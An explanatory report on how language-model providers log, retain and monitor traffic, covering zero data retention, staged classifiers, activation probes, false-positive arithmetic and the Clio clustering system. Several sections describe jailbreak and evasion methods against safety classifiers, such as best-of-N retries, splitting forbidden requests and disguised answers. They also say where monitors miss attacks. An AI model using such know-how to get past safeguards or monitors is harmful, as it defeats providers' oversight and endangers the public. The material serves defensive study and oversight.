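# Monitoring, logging and changing the rules of deployed language models

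## What does a provider see and store when people use its model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a translation, code or an instruction to other software. The largest models run in data centres, and people reach them over the internet. A model's provider is the company that runs it and offers it to others. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best-known providers. Many people never deal with a provider directly. They use a model through a deployer, an organisation that has built the model into its own product or work. An insurer that gives its claims staff an assistant built on a provider's model is a deployer.

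Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can closely monitor how people use its model. Providers look for fraud, cyberattacks and other breaches of their usage policies, the published rules on what a model may be used for. They also keep interaction logs, which are records of prompts, answers and the circumstances of each request, and they change the rules when a new kind of abuse appears. How much a provider can do depends on which data it has, where the data is stored and for how long.

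### The path of one request

Suppose a claims handler at the insurer pastes in a doctor's letter and asks the assistant for a summary. Along with the letter, the insurer's software sends a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and it may add documents from the company's files. It usually sends the earlier turns of the conversation too, sometimes all of them, because the model retains nothing between requests. Microsoft, which serves OpenAI's models from its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that the models themselves store no prompts or answers.

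The request stays encrypted until a machine at the edge of the service decrypts it. OpenAI uses a contractor, Cloudflare, for this step on its American and European regional addresses. The text is then held in working memory. A classifier, a program that scores text for a defined kind of harm, checks the prompt, the model writes its answer, and a classifier checks that too. Azure runs these checks while the model is answering, and Microsoft says the classifiers store neither the prompt nor the answer. If nothing else happened, the letter would be gone from the provider's systems once the summary was sent.

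Providers usually cache the model's intermediate calculations on a text, called key/value tensors, to avoid repeating them when the next request opens with the same text. OpenAI may hold these in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds its tensors in memory, along with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints that let a system recognise a text without storing it), and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. If the model searches the web or calls an outside service, part of the conversation also goes to another company, whose own retention rules apply.

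Some providers also deliberately copy exchanges into an abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI does this by default for its API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a model. The log can contain prompts, responses and the scores that classifiers gave them. Microsoft keeps a similar store, separated by customer, for human reviewers. Reviewers can open only material that Microsoft's system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern of use. A flag is an automatic mark that an exchange or account may break the rules.

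Saved history is a separate copy kept for the customer's convenience. In ChatGPT, it is the list of past chats. In the API, it depends on which address, or endpoint, the developer's software calls. By default, OpenAI's Responses endpoint stores each response so that the developer can continue the conversation later, while its Chat Completions endpoint does not. A single call to Responses can therefore leave OpenAI with two copies of the doctor's letter, one to check for misuse and one for the insurer's use, and switching off one does not remove the other. Files can add another copy. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete files the user saved separately.

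The last place a chat may be kept is training data, the text a provider uses to build its next models. In *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumer accounts, Anthropic promises not to train future models on chats that the user has deleted. However, deleted chats remain part of training runs already in progress and of models already trained.

### Content, metadata and derived records

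The words of the doctor's letter and the summary are content. The provider also collects metadata, which is data about the request other than its content. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists internet address, browser type, the date and time of each request, device identifiers, approximate location, payment details and transaction history.

Most of the privacy promises that providers make to businesses cover only content. OpenAI, for example, lets a customer choose the region where it stores content, but not where it stores what it calls system data, meaning account data, metadata and usage statistics. OpenAI also counts the schema for a structured output, a template that a developer writes to fix the format of the model's answers, as system data, though an outsider might expect it to be content. Anthropic caches such schemas separately from messages and warns health care customers not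 to put patient information in them, because they lack the protections that prompts have.

Derived records are the results of running a program on the content, and the standard example is a classifier score. A score may show that a text looked like a request for malware without including any of the text. Providers restrict these records less than the text itself. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts it has agreed not to store. It also keeps the scores for flagged chats longer than the chats themselves, according to its page *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. After the text is deleted, the score can still count against an account, but a reviewer can no longer check it against the text.

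A provider can also share classifier scores without sharing the text, which lets a model's maker learn about abuse without seeing what users typed. In an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS, Amazon's cloud company, reserved the right to compile classifier metrics and share them with the makers of the models it hosted, while stating that it did not store prompts and outputs or pass them on.

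### Two logs, and sometimes a third company

The insurer can keep its own log. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from several companies, a customer can turn on logging that records every call's full request, full response and metadata, along with the identity the software used to make the call. The customer chooses where the log is stored and who may read it, and AWS states that neither AWS nor the model makers can see the log.

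The insurer can find out which claims handler sent a request, while the provider normally sees the insurer's account and the address of its server. Anthropic rejects calls that come straight from a web browser if they are from customers whose prompts it does not store, so those customers have to route calls through their own systems. A deployer can choose to send Anthropic profiles of its end customers, which Anthropic classes as metadata and keeps until the deployer deletes them. The provider can also compare the insurer's traffic with that of all its other customers, which the insurer cannot do.

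A cloud company that hosts a model may hold the log instead of the model's maker. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft is the provider in the sense used here, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* currently describes a similar arrangement, in which AWS shares none of the traffic it stores with the model makers. The amount stored varies by model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps the traffic that classifiers flag. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic, with a temporary exemption for some customers. However, Anthropic handles the data when a customer buys Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate AWS product.

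### Consumer chat, business accounts and the API

In consumer chat, the provider deals directly with the user and holds nearly all the data from their use, including account details, device data and conversations. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. Temporary chats do not appear in the history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for a time for safety purposes. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may read a consumer's content to investigate abuse, handle support requests and legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Under Google's consumer terms of March 2025, when human reviewers had read a conversation with its Gemini chatbot, Google (2025) kept that copy apart from the user's account, and deleting the chat history did not delete it.

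With business accounts, employers can also access or control stored data. Administrators of a ChatGPT business workspace can read employees' content. OpenAI also offers larger customers a Compliance API, which provides a time-stamped record of conversations, uploaded files and stored memories. Employers can send this record to outside archiving software, as OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes. The archived copy then follows the employer's rules. Google likewise lets administrators of its business accounts decide how long Gemini conversations are kept, although it holds new chats for up to 72 hours even with history turned off.

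The API doesn't come with a chat window or a list of past chats, though the deployer can build them. The provider has its abuse-monitoring log and whatever the chosen endpoint stores. The same program can come under different terms depending on how a person signs in. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, comes under consumer terms when someone uses a personal subscription, and under commercial terms when the same person uses a key from their employer's API account.

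### Keeping data for safety is not training on it

A provider can store a conversation for a month without ever training on it, or train on a conversation that the user no longer sees. Permission to store data does not imply permission to train on it, or the reverse, and contracts with business customers usually treat the two separately. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in. When Anthropic began to require logs for its most capable models in 2026, some customers might reasonably have suspected that it wanted training data. The company denied this in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and added that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Customers have only the company's word about its motive, but the promise not to train is also in its published API terms.

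Consumers get a weaker separation. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers, using a coding scheme drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. These findings are uncertain because the published policies often left out essential information.

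In its notice on model training, Anthropic lists user inputs and outputs flagged for violating its usage policy as a source of training data, along with feedback and chats from users who opted in. Given its promise to API customers, the flagged material presumably comes from consumer accounts. A consumer's chats may therefore be used for training even if they opted out, if a classifier flags those chats.

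### Zero data retention

For businesses that cannot accept a provider logging their data, providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), under which they do not store prompts or outputs after responding, with stated exceptions. Anthropic describes this as not storing them "at rest" (on disk) after returning the response. OpenAI offers two options. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the abuse log but still allows features that save conversations. ZDR also keeps content out of the abuse log, and it prevents the main endpoints from saving responses even if a request asks for it. Under both options, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies.

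The exceptions matter as much as the rule:

- **Features that need storage.** Uploaded files and batch jobs, which a provider queues and runs later, cannot work without a stored copy. A ZDR customer who uses them steps outside the arrangement for that data, and with Anthropic nothing necessarily blocks the request.
- **Law.** Providers keep what a legal duty obliges them to keep. OpenAI retains images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting, whatever the contract.
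- **Flagged content.** Anthropic may keep a flagged exchange for up to two years, ZDR or no ZDR. OpenAI's ordinary ZDR has no such general clause for text, but OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice to a particular customer, to withdraw ZDR for certain models and then to store and read what its classifiers flag.
- **Records other than content.** Metadata and classifier results usually stay.
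- **Particular models.** Anthropic's covered models, its name for models capable enough that it requires 30 days of logs, fall outside its original form of ZDR unless the company expressly authorises it.

"Zero retention" therefore means different things at different providers, and its meaning is still widening. Anthropic now also uses the term for an arrangement that keeps logs in storage the customer controls, so it calls its original arrangement Legacy ZDR. Whether the newer arrangement settles the 2026 dispute over tracking misuse without the provider's own logs is discussed later in this report. Customers also have limited ways to verify what they are promised. An Azure customer approved to turn off storage for abuse monitoring can check that a setting named ContentLogging reads "false", but this confirms only the setting, and the customer must trust that the data isn't being stored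 for that purpose.

### Known harms and anomalies

A classifier scores each text against a category of harm that its builders have defined, such as help with making a nerve agent. It passes anything outside that category as normal, however strange. Anomaly detection builds a profile of ordinary use, for one account or for the whole service, and flags whatever departs from it. Computer security has long used both methods to detect intruders, and the same tradeoff applies to language models. An anomaly detector can catch abuse that nobody has foreseen, but it will also flag an honest customer whose usage changes because they have just launched a new product.

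Stolen credentials show why a provider wants stored logs as well as harm classifiers. A thief with an insurer's API key may ask for ordinary code, which a harm classifier won't flag. The request is suspicious because the insurer's account has never asked for code before, or never at four in the morning. Anthropic gave thefts of this kind as one of its reasons for storing logs, since they are hard to spot without knowing what is normal for the customer.

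A search that spans many requests can be detection of a known harm rather than anomaly detection. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. The method is well known, so a program can look for exactly that pattern. The program does need to see more than one request, as Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI likewise acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the checks it already uses under zero data retention judge each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may show only across several.

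Detecting misuse, keeping records and changing the rules therefore depend on one another. A detector that looks beyond a single exchange needs records to search, and records are of little use for safety until a detector leads someone to them. A reviewer may then be the first to find a new kind of abuse, which the provider can address with a new classifier, a stricter usage policy or a different system prompt. The provider can check later logs to see whether the change stopped the abuse or mostly got in the way of honest customers. Rule changes can also affect which records are kept. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models because it had concluded that it could not detect certain attacks without records.

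## How is a single exchange checked for misuse?

The classifiers that score a prompt and its answer usually work in stages, because a check accurate enough to act on takes too much compute to run on every exchange. A check that needs less compute screens every exchange and passes a small share to the more accurate one. If the second check also flags the exchange, the provider may block the answer, send the request to a weaker model, store a copy of the exchange or queue it for a human reviewer.

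If the doctor's letter that the insurer's claims handler pasted in describes an opioid overdose, the lightweight first check may well flag it for the second check, since drug names and lethal doses also appear in requests that a provider wants to stop. The second check covers the whole letter and the request for a summary, so it should clear it. The claims handler may notice a short pause, or nothing.

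### Classifiers that read the text

Anthropic has published more than most providers about how its text classifiers work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making nerve agents. The researchers generated training examples from the list, so they could produce new ones whenever the rules changed. One classifier scored the prompt, and a second scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off midway.

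According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse a further 0.38% of harmless queries. These figures are for a second version, which Anthropic tested on synthetic attacks, as its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), acknowledges. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers, but it refused too many queries and cost too much to run.

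Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later reported two families of attack that got past the pair of classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer text, where each looks harmless, and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the attacker has the model answer in disguised language that looks innocent to a classifier that checks only the answer. Both methods make the model perform worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack with a smaller penalty.

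Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt, a batch of words at a time. To test it, Anthropic offered outside testers bounties of up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such methods against the old pair in 695,000 queries and two against the exchange classifier in 226,000. But the exchange classifier took 50% more computing power to run than the pair, which already took a lot.

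### Probes that read the activations

To choose each word, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe turns those numbers into a score. Since the model has computed them anyway, the probe adds almost no work. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has this form:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on one of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate text classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe's score is ready at the same time as the token, so the user doesn't wait for it.

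Training a probe to score an unfinished answer is hard because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often opens innocently. A probe that learned to treat every word of such an exchange as harmful would also flag similar openings in harmless exchanges. The researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a flag, and weighted the training towards the passages that the probe scored as most harmful. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attack testing, the probe did almost as well as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

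Long prompts cause a different failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A plain linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful lines barely change an average over several hundred thousand tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The researchers instead trained a more elaborate probe only on short prompts and used its highest average score over any ten-token window, which reduced the share of missed attacks to 3%.

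The researchers selected that probe for further tests, where it did less well. It missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, 26% of those that built up over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as innocent-seeming stories. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. The researchers also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to do the same job. It missed only 21% of the rewritten attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions. Using a larger model therefore doesn't improve every result, and it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as the probe.

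### What the staged systems achieve

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. The system passed prompts the probe scored very low, flagged those it scored very high, and sent only the rest, about 8%, to the language model. The combination had a lower weighted error rate than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, and the test covered prompts but not answers. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

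Cunningham and colleagues report results from live traffic. In their final system, a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built on Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system acts on a weighted average of the two scores. They ran the system in shadow mode for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic alongside the working safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The table compares this system with earlier ones.

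| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

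The cost column compares the classifiers with one another, not with the model they guard. Anthropic puts the last system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, which is consistent with the column, since 3.5% of the earlier 23.7% is a little under 1%. The cost reduction is large and clear. The drop in refusals is less clear than the headline comparison with 0.38% suggests, because the researchers' rebuild of the old system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

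There is even less evidence on robustness. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the previous system's rate, they would have found between one and two, so the result is compatible with no improvement in robustness. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. Expert testers outside the programme found one against the earlier of the two, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

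OpenAI uses a similar sequence, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first determines whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, and a language model trained on OpenAI's safety policy then judges whether the answer violates that policy. For its two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that run on the models' activations. If these detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system stops sending words to the user while a second check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes. Most users never experience this delay, and those who do mostly see a pause mid-sentence.

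On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's full sequence caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures, which makes them hard to judge because a system that flagged everything would score 100%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got past the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policy and live classifier results. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they reported, but the institute expected to find more.

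A provider can also check an exchange after the answer has gone out. Both Anthropic and OpenAI list this offline monitoring among their safeguards. Because the user isn't waiting, the provider can use a slower and more capable model, or check only a sample. But the user already has the answer, so the provider can act only against the next request or the account. Unlike a live check, an offline check also needs a stored copy of the exchange.

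Some live checks still require a lot of compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring every external use of the model that involves tools, in case the model itself takes actions nobody authorised, and calls the compute required "significant". Such checks cover the model's reasoning and actions as well as the text the user reads.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 950 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is just under 1% (950 of roughly 101,000).

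In general, if a fraction h of exchanges is harmful, and the classifier catches a fraction r of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then:

precision = r·h / (r·h + f·(1 − h))

When h is far smaller than f, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so lowering f improves precision far more than raising r does. In the example, raising r from 95% to 100% would add 50 correct flags but leave precision at about 1%.

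A second check can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose it keeps 95% of the correct flags from the first stage and only 1% of the false ones. About 902 harmful exchanges and 1,000 harmless ones remain flagged, and precision rises to about 47%. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, reviewing everything the first stage flagged would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days, while reviewing the flags left after the second stage would take 20. The second stage also misses 48 harmful exchanges, in addition to the 50 that the first stage missed.

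The 47% figure assumes that the two stages make errors independently, which may not be true. Both may misjudge the same exchanges, such as a toxicologist's question about how a nerve agent acts on the body. If the second check cleared only 70% of the false flags because it also misjudged the rest, 30,000 would remain and precision would be about 3%. Shared errors are especially likely when two classifiers were trained on the same examples or built from the same underlying model.

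If both checks tend to miss the same harmful exchanges, the second wrongly clears fewer of the ones the first caught, so the sequence misses less than it would if their misses were independent. An attacker who has learned what gets past the first check is still a danger, because the second check never runs on those exchanges.

Providers try to combine checks that make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less with each other than two text classifiers did, although all had learned from similar data. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result gives little information about whether the two raise false alarms on the same harmless questions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training its classifiers, and says it does this to make the two less correlated.

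The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's production figures. Its second stage refused about 0.9% of the exchanges the probe escalated, close to the 1% in the example, but the probe escalated 5.5% of all traffic, compared with 0.1% in the example. At 100 million exchanges a day, the system would refuse about 50,000. If 1,000 of the 100 million were harmful and the system caught them all, its precision would still be only 2%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests are harmful, so the actual precision could be higher or lower. A precision of 2% may be tolerable for automatic refusals, which annoy harmless users, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

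### Where to set the threshold

A classifier flags an exchange when its score passes a threshold set by the provider. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless users. When checks run in sequence, the first can have a low threshold because a false alarm there uses only a little extra computing. The final check needs a higher one unless the provider is willing to turn away honest customers.

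When setting thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false flag on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false flag on a harmless question about security. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, so a provider should almost never flag someone who has nothing to do with hacking, but it is acceptable to occasionally flag a security student.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Fable 5, whose abilities in biology and hacking it considered more dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin". Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. Anthropic has also published the categories its cyber classifiers use. The classifiers should block prohibited uses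 such as ransomware, as well as high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as writing exploits. They should allow ordinary debugging, but they block a large fraction of the low-risk security work in between.

After Amazon researchers reported a way past these safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which is the usual trade-off in setting a threshold, but no figure is given for that increase.

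How low a provider can set the threshold depends partly on what happens to flagged requests. Fable 5 passes them to a less capable Claude model, so a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This allowed Anthropic to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to the weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut these diversions by about 85%. A better classifier can reduce false alarms with less loss of detection than raising the threshold would cause.

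Thresholds can also differ between users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, while security researchers it has vetted can get more help than the public. These adjustments rely on what the provider knows about the account, which a classifier cannot learn from the exchange alone.

Developers also choose whether to tell users that a safeguard has acted. Attackers can keep testing a visible safeguard until they get past it, but users wrongly caught by a hidden one have no way to know, and so no reason to complain. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Anthropic's explanation that it had hidden one set of Fable 5's safeguards because it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards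 visible.

### What a single exchange leaves out

Many harmful requests are identical to harmless ones. A company's security tester and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into a server, but only the tester has the owner's permission. Anthropic makes this point about its high-risk cyber category, which it blocks for Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify legitimate users. A more accurate classifier would not solve the problem, because the text of a request doesn't show whether the user has permission.

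Harm can also build up slowly. A classifier may catch this within one conversation, since each request usually includes the earlier turns. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and it can give the models safety signals from the user's other conversations. Without such signals, checks on a new conversation don't take the user's earlier ones into account.

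Checking each exchange separately also misses repeated attempts, which is why best-of-N jailbreaking can work. If an attack gets past a check once in 100 tries on average, and each try is independent, an attacker who makes 300 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Published error rates per exchange therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do, unless the provider also counts failed attempts.

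The most dangerous users may not stand out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each for risk. A group that had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against governments and critical infrastructure scored highest, at 100 out of 100. It had used 30 hacking techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many, and some low-risk accounts had used more. The group differed in having built software that chained the steps together, so that Claude could carry out much of the attack without a person directing it. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many others looked ordinary enough to escape. Finding them requires comparing exchanges with one another, using methods such as clustering and tests on traffic patterns.

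## How is misuse found that no one thought to look for?

A provider can find misuse that no classifier was built to detect by grouping a large sample of conversations by what people asked for, then looking through the groups. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this. An analyst might notice thousands of requests for keywords on one subject, all from accounts with no visible connection, and investigate. A provider can also run a statistical test on a block of requests to see whether it differs from ordinary traffic, though the test doesn't identify what changed.

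### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the system, which starts with a random sample of conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, what language they used, and how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls these answers facets. An ordinary program computes simple facets, such as the number of turns. The researchers instruct the model to leave out all proper nouns, including the names of people and places, so if someone had pasted in a doctor's letter, the facet for their request might be "summarise a medical letter for an insurance claim".

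An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It picks k centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic may use many thousands of clusters, but it keeps the exact number secret because an abuser who knew it could work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming a separate cluster.

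A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart. To build a hierarchy, the model then proposes broader categories for neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the category to fit its contents. It repeats these steps until a few dozen top-level categories remain. Analysts can browse from "writing" down to a cluster of formulaic web articles, or colour a map of the clusters by a facet such as how often Claude refused.

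Before analysts see anything, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model rates how easily each remaining description could identify someone, and Clio removes those rated too identifying. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, most of it for reading them.

These last two steps apply only when Anthropic uses Clio for research. The safety version skips the minimum sizes and the audit because abuse investigators want to find small rings of accounts. Its results can also be traced to individual accounts, as Anthropic states in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them. The privacy of users whose conversations it analyses therefore depends on Anthropic's access controls. Both versions exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations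 with zero data retention agreements.

### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, then had Claude divide each into narrower ones and generate a total of 19,476 conversations for them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. The researchers then gave Clio the 20 categories and had it assign each cluster to the best fit. It put 94% of conversations in the right category overall, and at least 92% in every language. Random guessing would get 5% right.

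Real traffic is harder than the test in some ways. Models from the same family wrote and summarised the test conversations, and Clio received the correct top-level categories. When Clio generated its own categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it filed many questions about geopolitics under a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Anthropic also estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, cover several topics, but Clio assigns each one to a single cluster.

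On a second synthetic set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. This figure matters more for finding misuse. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which may have worsened both the test conversations and the clustering. Some of their 18 categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Confusing those two would count as an error in the test but would hardly mislead an investigator.

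The researchers also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of them accurate, and 98% of those for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The most common mistake was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. About 3% of the conversations in each cluster did not clearly belong there.

### The abuse it uncovered

Clio grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the free service and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Investigators also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these schemes used formats that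 a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio clustered each scheme's conversations because their summaries were similar in meaning.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected trouble but didn't know what form it would take. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024, the company clustered conversations in which Claude used that ability. Before the US elections that year, it clustered conversations about American politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already prohibited.

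Clio found instances of misuse that no existing check had caught, which is useful, but every published case is a familiar kind of harm. Spam and unauthorised resale, for example, existed long before language models. Tamkin and colleagues did not report how many suspicious clusters proved innocent, so the method's precision is unknown. Anthropic has staff review conversations before it acts against an account and does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

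Clio is also poor at finding rare misuse. One person's extremely dangerous request will not form a cluster, and its summary may go unnoticed among hundreds of harmless ones, so there may be misuse even when a search with Clio finds none.

### Checking the classifiers against the clusters

Clustering can also reveal where a provider's classifiers go wrong. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each a concern score from 1 to 5. For every cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Clusters where they diverged can point to classifier errors.

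Where the classifiers flagged a lot and the concern score was low, the flags were probably false positives. The classifiers had flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They may have flagged the CV requests because CVs contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone.

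A cluster with a high concern score but few flagged conversations suggested that the classifiers were missing violations. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's policy covered translations too. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

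An engineer can learn little from a single disagreement between two scores, since either could be wrong by chance. A cluster of disagreements points to a systematic error, and its name suggests what to add to the training examples. But the method treats Claude's concern score as the truth. On the 200 conversations that people also rated, Claude's ranking and theirs had a correlation of 0.84, which is good but leaves room for shared mistakes. The comparison will not expose a new kind of abuse if Claude and the classifiers both score it as harmless. A missed flag also doesn't mean the user got what they wanted, because Claude may have refused.

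### What has extended Clio since 2024

Anthropic developed a method called hierarchical summarisation for its computer-use feature. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can see an overview of a pattern of use before reading any of it in full. The method is meant to catch both expected and new harms. Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original text, which is sensible because a summary can reveal a lot.

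In August 2026, Anthropic renamed Clio as Anthropic Insights and announced that outside researchers had used it. According to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations. Before sharing the results, Anthropic removed or altered the clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards, which made up less than 5% of the total. When a research run turns up violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, so studies designed for other purposes can produce leads on misuse.

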